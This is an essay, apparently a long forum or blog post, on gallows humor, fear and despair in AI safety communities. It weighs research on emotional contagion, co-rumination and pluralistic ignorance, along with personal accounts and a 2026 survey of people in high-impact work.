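By the time a paramedic jokes about an accident back at the ambulance station, it is too late to prevent it, and the joke helps her leave it behind. Many people who expect doom, however, think they can still make their own deaths less likely. If joking helps them avoid the subject, they may miss chances to do so.

People in AI safety communities may also joke more often than paramedics do. Paramedics' jokes may cluster around bad calls, but the AI catastrophe these communities fear has no set date, so they can joke about it every day for years. That makes the paramedics' warning about chronic reliance on gallows humor more relevant here than their praise for it.

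Some other groups are closer to AI safety communities because they joked about a continuing threat to themselves. *Do Dark Humour Users Have Dark Tendencies?* mentions people with cancer who found relief on an online forum by joking about embarrassing experiences. Samson and Gross cite prisoners of war who made fun of their guards and their hardships, and gained a sense of mastery over a situation they couldn't control. But these people knew they were ill or captive, and the prisoners' stories come from survivors.

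The short-term relief probably carries over to AI safety communities, since it appears in groups as different as Swiss students and people recovering from depression. There is much less reason to expect a lasting benefit from daily jokes about doom, and the details of a joke may matter more than its subject.

Suppose a researcher comes back from the dentist and tells her colleagues that her new crown should last fifteen years, so she asked whether they had a cheaper one. She actually paid for the good crown. The joke treats extinction as a question of value for money, and it is partly funny because she bought a crown meant to last longer than she says she expects to live. A colleague admits hesitating over a mattress with a ten-year guarantee. She returns to her experiment after a minute's break from the dread, knowing that she isn't the only one who thinks about such things.

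Now suppose she canceled the appointment and the tooth still hurts. The same joke is now an excuse, and it implies that she isn't worth repairing, which is close to self-defeating humor. People laugh, and the conversation ends before anyone asks about the tooth. She has made similar jokes every day for months, always assuming that everyone will be dead within fifteen years, and people rarely interrupt a joke to dispute its premise. A new colleague who puts the chance of doom at 10% laughs along and goes home thinking that the senior staff have given up. Nobody could tell from the joke alone whether it was helping her cope or giving her an excuse, but a friend could ask whether she got the crown.

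## Do fear and despair spread at hubs, at events and online?

A new colleague may laugh at a doom joke, go home thinking the senior staff have given up, and be gloomier at work the next day. If this happens often, putting worried people in the same houses and offices does some harm. But a hub can also be gloomy for other reasons.

### Four reasons a hub might be gloomy

Suppose a researcher moves into a group house in Berkeley and finds her housemates frightened of AI. The fear may have spread from one housemate to another, a process psychologists call emotional contagion. If so, she should become more frightened after she moves in, even in a month without AI news, and less frightened after she moves out.

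Or frightened people may have chosen to live there. Someone in Ohio who lies awake worrying about AI has more reason to move to Berkeley than someone who thinks AI is overhyped. If this sorting explains the gloom, the housemates were frightened before they came, and living there didn't change their moods much.

The housemates may also be reacting to the same news, in which case people who follow AI from a farmhouse in Wales would become gloomier in the same week. Similarly, a woman who hears a convincing argument for doom over dinner has a reason to be afraid even if everyone at the table is cheerful.

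Finally, each housemate may be fairly calm but conclude from the others' talk of doom that they are terrified. In that case, people answering an anonymous questionnaire would report less fear than they attributed to the rest of the house.

Several of these could be true at once. To separate them, researchers could measure the moods of applicants to fellowships in Berkeley, then follow those who get in and those who narrowly miss out. Nobody seems to have done this, so the evidence on contagion comes from other groups.

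### Sad posts on Facebook

Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock (2014) ran an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users for one week in January 2012. For some users, software hid between 10% and 90% of friends' posts that contained positive words. For others, it hid posts that contained negative words. For comparison groups, it hid a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted emotional words in the users' own posts.

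People who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words and four more negative words per ten thousand. People who saw fewer negative posts used seven fewer negative words and six more positive words per ten thousand. The average post had about 40 words, so the drop in positive words amounted to about one word in every 25 posts. The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call even 0.2 small.

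Because what each person saw was assigned at random, neither sorting nor the week's news can explain the result. But the researchers measured only the words people posted, which may not reflect how they felt. For example, someone who sees that her friends are having a bad week may decide not to post her holiday photos out of tact, which sociologists would call following a display rule.

Kramer and his colleagues argued that tiny effects matter on a site as large as Facebook because they could change hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That argument applies much less to a community of a few thousand people. On the other hand, Facebook users were reading about many subjects, and a week of forum posts about extinction is a much stronger exposure to fear and despair.

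The experiment also caused an ethics dispute, because nobody had asked the users whether they wanted to take part. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent. Cornell University, where two of them worked, decided that its ethics board didn't need to oversee the study because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the data collection might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. He added that the federal rules on consent did not apply to Facebook because it was a private company. The journal did not withdraw the paper, and the dispute over consent does not cast doubt on its results.

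Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, used rain to test whether emotions spread between friends on Facebook. Rain changed the emotional content of people's posts, and also that of posts by their friends in cities where it wasn't raining. They estimated that for each person rain affected directly, one or two others changed what they expressed. Researchers can't easily copy this method for AI, since a new model comes out in every city on the same day.

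People can also keep themselves frightened online without being influenced by frightened friends. Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, guessed on the 80,000 Hours podcast that at least 97% of the time, someone who checks a worrying news story is only reminded of a danger they already knew about. He compared this to a friend who is afraid of flying, studies the forecast before every trip and cancels if the weather looks doubtful. The friend flies regularly but learns only that flying is safe for people who check the forecast. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, noted that flying is safe and AI may not be, but agreed that reading every update doesn't make anyone safer.

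### Happy neighbors and contagious acne

The best-known evidence that moods spread offline comes from Framingham, Massachusetts. Fowler and Christakis (2008) followed 4,739 people from 1983 to 2003 in *Dynamic spread of happiness in a large social network*. They counted a person as happy only if she gave the best possible answer to each of four questions about the past week, such as whether she had enjoyed life.

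When a friend living within a mile became happy, a person's chance of being happy rose by 25%, which would turn a 60% chance into 75%. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 57%. A next-door neighbor who became happy raised the chance by 34%, and a live-in spouse by 8%. Friends who lived farther away had no significant effect, and neither did coworkers.

At face value, this suggests that housemates in Berkeley affect one another's moods more than people who only share an office do. But it only weakly supports the idea that despair spreads, because happy contacts consistently raised a person's chance of being happy, while an additional unhappy contact made little or no difference.

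Fowler and Christakis knew that friends might be similarly happy because happy people choose happy friends, or because friends share a good neighborhood or a bad recession. They adjusted for how happy both people had been at the previous examination. They also found that friends had more influence on people who had named them as friends than on people who hadn't named them back. Shared surroundings wouldn't easily explain that difference, because a recession, for example, should affect both people equally.

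Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, tested such methods on things that friends can't plausibly catch from each other. In data on 4,300 to 5,400 American adolescents, having a friend with acne was associated with 62% higher odds of acne, and having a friend with headaches with 47% higher odds of headaches. Height appeared to be contagious too. When they adjusted for the friends' shared surroundings, all three effects shrank and none was statistically significant. Height is the clearest failure of the methods, because the margins of error for acne and headaches included no effect even before this adjustment.

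Christakis defended similar work on obesity in *Are your friends making you fat?* (Yale Daily News, 2009). He agreed that people choose similar friends and share surroundings, but said his analysis had accounted for both. The critics showed that standard methods can detect contagion where there is none. Happiness may still spread, but the Framingham percentages are not a good basis for predicting what happens in a group house.

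A study that Fowler and Christakis cite is more useful here. College students who were randomly assigned a mildly depressed roommate became increasingly depressed over three months. Because the assignment was random, this can't be explained by similar people choosing to live together. But the students may have become unhappy because a depressed roommate is poor company, rather than because they caught the roommate's mood.

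### Going over it again

Friends might pass on distress through co-rumination, a term the psychologist Amanda Rose introduced in 2002 for discussing problems with a friend at length, returning to them repeatedly, speculating about them and dwelling on bad feelings. In her survey of 608 schoolchildren in the third to ninth grades, girls co-ruminated more than boys. Children who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety.

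A questionnaire can't show whether the talking made children anxious or anxious children wanted to talk. Ten years later, Rose and Rebecca Schwartz-Mette followed 274 pairs of friends for six months in *Co-rumination mediates contagion of internalizing symptoms within youths' friendships*. Depressive symptoms spread between friends at every age, and anxiety spread among girls and older boys. Co-rumination helped explain the spread of depressive symptoms, but ordinary self-disclosure didn't explain the spread of depression or anxiety.

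This distinction matters for people who want AI safety communities to be more open about grief. Suppose two housemates read a frightening forecast and admit to each other that it upset them. They may sleep better for having said so. If they discuss it again every night for a week, picturing how the end would come and whether it would hurt, they may become closer friends but feel worse.

AI safety researchers can't avoid the subject altogether, because going over the problem is their job, but they can notice whether a conversation is making progress. The findings come from children who chose their friends, so they are only a reason to suspect the same happens among adults in Berkeley.

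### Misreading the room

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge one another in this way. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993) found a clear case at Princeton University when they asked undergraduates how comfortable they were with drinking on campus, and how comfortable the average student was. The undergraduates typically thought the average student was more comfortable than themselves. This could not be true of the group as a whole, because the average student's comfort is the average of all the students' own comfort.

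A student at a party who laughs to hide her doubts can easily assume that the others have none, because she sees only their laughter. Over a term, the male students' attitudes moved toward the norm they had imagined, but the female students' attitudes didn't.

Wardwell (1999), in an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, says that people who misread a group change their behavior to fit the norm they imagine, even if they used to find that behavior unacceptable, and feel alienated from the group. For example, a newcomer to Lighthaven might put the chance of doom at 10% and assume that everyone else is close to 90%. She might start to talk more darkly to fit in, and the next newcomer would then take her for someone who has lost hope.

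People can make the opposite mistake in places where fear is embarrassing. Scammell and DivineMango (2022), in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, recommend an essay by Katja Grace about people who are afraid of looking silly if they seem too worried about AI. Grace advises them to practice voicing slightly embarrassing concerns, which makes it easier for others to do the same. In a house where calm is embarrassing, the equivalent would be to admit to feeling calm.

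Teaching people that they misjudge their peers' feelings has helped elsewhere. In *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, Schroeder and Prentice (1998) had some new students discuss how people misjudge their peers' comfort with drinking, while others discussed how to make their own decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking less than the second. A hub could survey its members anonymously about how frightened they are and how frightened they think the others are, then publish both averages.

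### From a country walk to a wall chart

In 2023 a member of London's effective altruism community published an essay about gradually becoming afraid of AI. It covers six years in short scenes, which the writer warned came from a so-so memory. Different explanations for the fear fit different scenes.

The account begins in late summer 2017 with a walk in the Mendip Hills, during a retreat about donations and careers. A cheerful researcher from Google DeepMind said that AI would soon be able to do anything a human can, but the writer didn't really believe him. Sorting played some part in their meeting, since people who spend a weekend discussing how to do good are more likely than most to meet an AI researcher. But fear didn't spread between them, because neither was afraid.

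In 2018, after more conversations like this, the writer listened to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* while cycling around a London park, and at the time was more worried about sunburn than AI. Over the following weeks, the danger began to feel like an approaching storm. The book's arguments explain this fear better than contagion does, since the writer heard them in an audiobook. The fear eased a little when a friend at a restaurant said that experts thought very powerful AI was at least 40 years away, so other people's company can calm a person as well as alarm them.

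In January 2020, colleagues in a Westminster pub agreed that the government was overreacting to a virus in China. One of them, who later wrote about it, had begun to think that even a small chance of a pandemic might justify a strong reaction, but didn't say so and was partly reassured by a colleague's confidence. This may have been a case of pluralistic ignorance. If anyone else at the table had the same doubt and also kept quiet, each would have taken the other's silence for agreement.

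At a party in the summer of 2022, an alignment researcher told a writer about a plan to use a small, trustworthy AI to check a superintelligent one, which he likened to creating Godzilla to fight Mega-Godzilla. He also said that nobody at his organization paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need it. The writer wondered for weeks whether to cut back too. The researcher had started to spread a belief and a custom, but he was in an excellent mood. He may also have been wrong about his colleagues' reasons, since some may have paid the minimum because they needed the money for rent.

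By February 2023 the writer felt a vague doom most mornings and pictured swarms of killer drones over the rooftops of East London. The essay suggests several possible causes, including OpenAI's rapid progress, many posts about timelines and the probability of doom, the winter dark, a tendency toward anxiety and a project without secure funding. The feeling could have come from shared news, contagion through the forums or the writer's own temperament, and the writer couldn't separate these influences.

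At a family lunch that Easter, the writer told relatives about the fear. They looked concerned, and the writer felt relieved to have told them. This was ordinary self-disclosure, with no sign of co-rumination.

In June 2023 the writer hosted an event on AI governance for about 70 people. As guests arrived, they stuck notes on a wall chart to show how soon they expected human-level AI and how likely they thought it was to cause a catastrophe. The largest cluster was around 20 years and a 25% chance of catastrophe. The second largest was around seven years and a 75% chance, and looking at it gave the writer a pang of fear while the guests ate and chatted eagerly.

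Nobody in the room looked frightened, so the fear in this scene came from what people believed. The chart also helped prevent misreading by showing that the most pessimistic guests weren't the largest group. A private poll would have done this better, because guests could see the notes already on the wall and some may have placed theirs near the others.

It is hard to find a scene where someone else's gloom clearly spread to the writer. Most of the people who alarmed the writer were cheerful at the time.

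### Saving for retirement

Nate Soares of MIRI told The Atlantic in 2025 that he doesn't put money into his 401(k), an American retirement account, because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told the magazine he also expects little use for such savings, because he expects everything to be automated by the time he could withdraw the money, if people are still here.

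Someone who hears such remarks learns what these men believe, but may also conclude that serious people in the field don't save for retirement. Many listeners would be making a mistake if they copied them. A woman who puts the chance of doom before her retirement at 25% still has, by her own estimate, a 75% chance of avoiding it, and she will then need savings unless AI has made everybody rich.

### The 2026 survey

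Clearer Thinking invited people on the Effective Altruism Forum to take an anonymous survey about the psychological challenges of high-impact work. It was open to anyone who worked, or used to work, on problems such as AI safety, animal welfare, climate change or global health. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field.

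Rodriguez (2026), in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, reports that the most common problem among respondents was difficulty switching off from work, at 68%. Impostor syndrome (the secret fear of not being good enough for one's position) affected 60%, loneliness or isolation 32%, and hopelessness or depression 29%, while only 22% reported a fear of death. About 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

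People who had struggled had more reason to answer a survey on this subject, so the true rates are probably lower. Even in a random sample of 80 people, the margin of error on the 29% would be about ten percentage points either way. Someone who presented the results in a forum post as a problem for AI safety acknowledged not having checked whether people in AI safety answered like the other respondents. Rodriguez doesn't compare people at hubs with people elsewhere, so the survey can't show whether living in Berkeley makes anyone feel worse.

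A commenter on that post used a chatbot to find comparable figures for doctoral students and postdocs:

| Problem | Survey respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression |
| Anxiety | 54% | 17% had clinically significant symptoms |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely or very severely lonely |
| Impostor feelings | 60% | 42% had them frequently |
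| Thoughts of leaving | 45%, including cutting back | 51%, over work-related mental health |

The academic figures come from several studies, and the loneliness study took place during the Covid pandemic. The questions also differ. Ticking "anxiety" on a list is much easier than scoring above a clinical threshold, so the gap between 54% and 17% is weak evidence of a real difference in anxiety.

Still, the commenter had a good point that long hours, weak boundaries and competition for status would be enough to explain the distress, though people in AI safety may like to think they are distressed because they feel responsible for the fate of the world. Someone replied that academia is notorious for poor mental health, bad pay and insecure jobs. AI safety has more money, so if its people are just as unhappy, the prospect of catastrophe may be the reason.

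Another reply disputed that AI safety jobs are secure. It cited an estimate of about 1,100 full-time positions at AI safety organizations in 2025 and a forecast of at least 2,000 research fellowship places for 2026, many of them short or part-time. In one group of 18 people followed after MATS, a well-known fellowship, 17% were unemployed five months later.

The comparison therefore weakens the claim that this culture is unusually harmful, but it doesn't show that the culture is harmless. Fear of extinction could be making people in AI safety miserable, while people in university laboratories are miserable for other reasons. A better study would compare machine learning researchers who expect doom with those who don't, all on similar short contracts.

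### Arriving and leaving

Some people feel worse when nobody around them shares their fear. The London essay describes a doctoral student in 2021 who thought AI would kill him and whose whole lab regarded this as science fiction, which made him feel lonely and "a bit crazy". A year later he had quit the doctorate and felt much better, though he still thought AI would probably kill him. Quitting may itself have improved his mood, as it does for many doctoral students, and the writer had suspected at the time that lockdown was partly to blame for the low mood.

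A participant in the "Plz Don't Kill Us" fellowship at Lighthaven described returning home to an ordinary job in Philadelphia. The Bay Area had enough AI safety people to fill a sports league, and playing soccer with some of them had been fun. Elsewhere, the participant found it "a bit crazymaking" even to think about AI safety, because so few people understood. They advised people who live outside the Bay and don't work in the field to call their representatives every month or two, delete Twitter and otherwise not think about it too much. This is the clearest account of a hub relieving loneliness, but coming home after a month in a house full of new friends is often a letdown, whether or not those friends worry about AI.

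Being with other people can help even when nobody discusses feelings. A commenter from another safety-critical industry recalled working groups where people from different companies met to solve technical problems. They weren't support groups, but the commenter no longer felt alone with a difficult safety issue.

Seeing others endure misery can also keep someone in a bad situation. One person who had moved into a high-impact career wrote in a survey response, later posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, that for years they were no longer productive, generous or happy. They carried on because many of the effective altruists they knew were miserable too and hadn't stopped working. They seem to have learned from those around them that feeling terrible and carrying on was normal in this line of work. Valentine's breakdown also came after years in the community, though he blamed an older pain.

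It is harder to tell whether fear and despair spread between people at events. The attendee who went home from the 2025 Solstice angry and sad may have picked up some of those feelings from the crowd, but the program was meant to bring up grief and might have had the same effect on someone watching alone.

Moving to a hub could make someone less lonely but also expose them to other people's despair. A woman who moves to Berkeley may be relieved to find friends who take her fears about AI seriously, and then spend every evening discussing the latest forecast with them. She could look for the source of her gloom by recording her mood each night, starting a month before she leaves Ohio. If the Ohio entries are already as gloomy as the later ones from Berkeley, she will know that the gloom began before she met her housemates.
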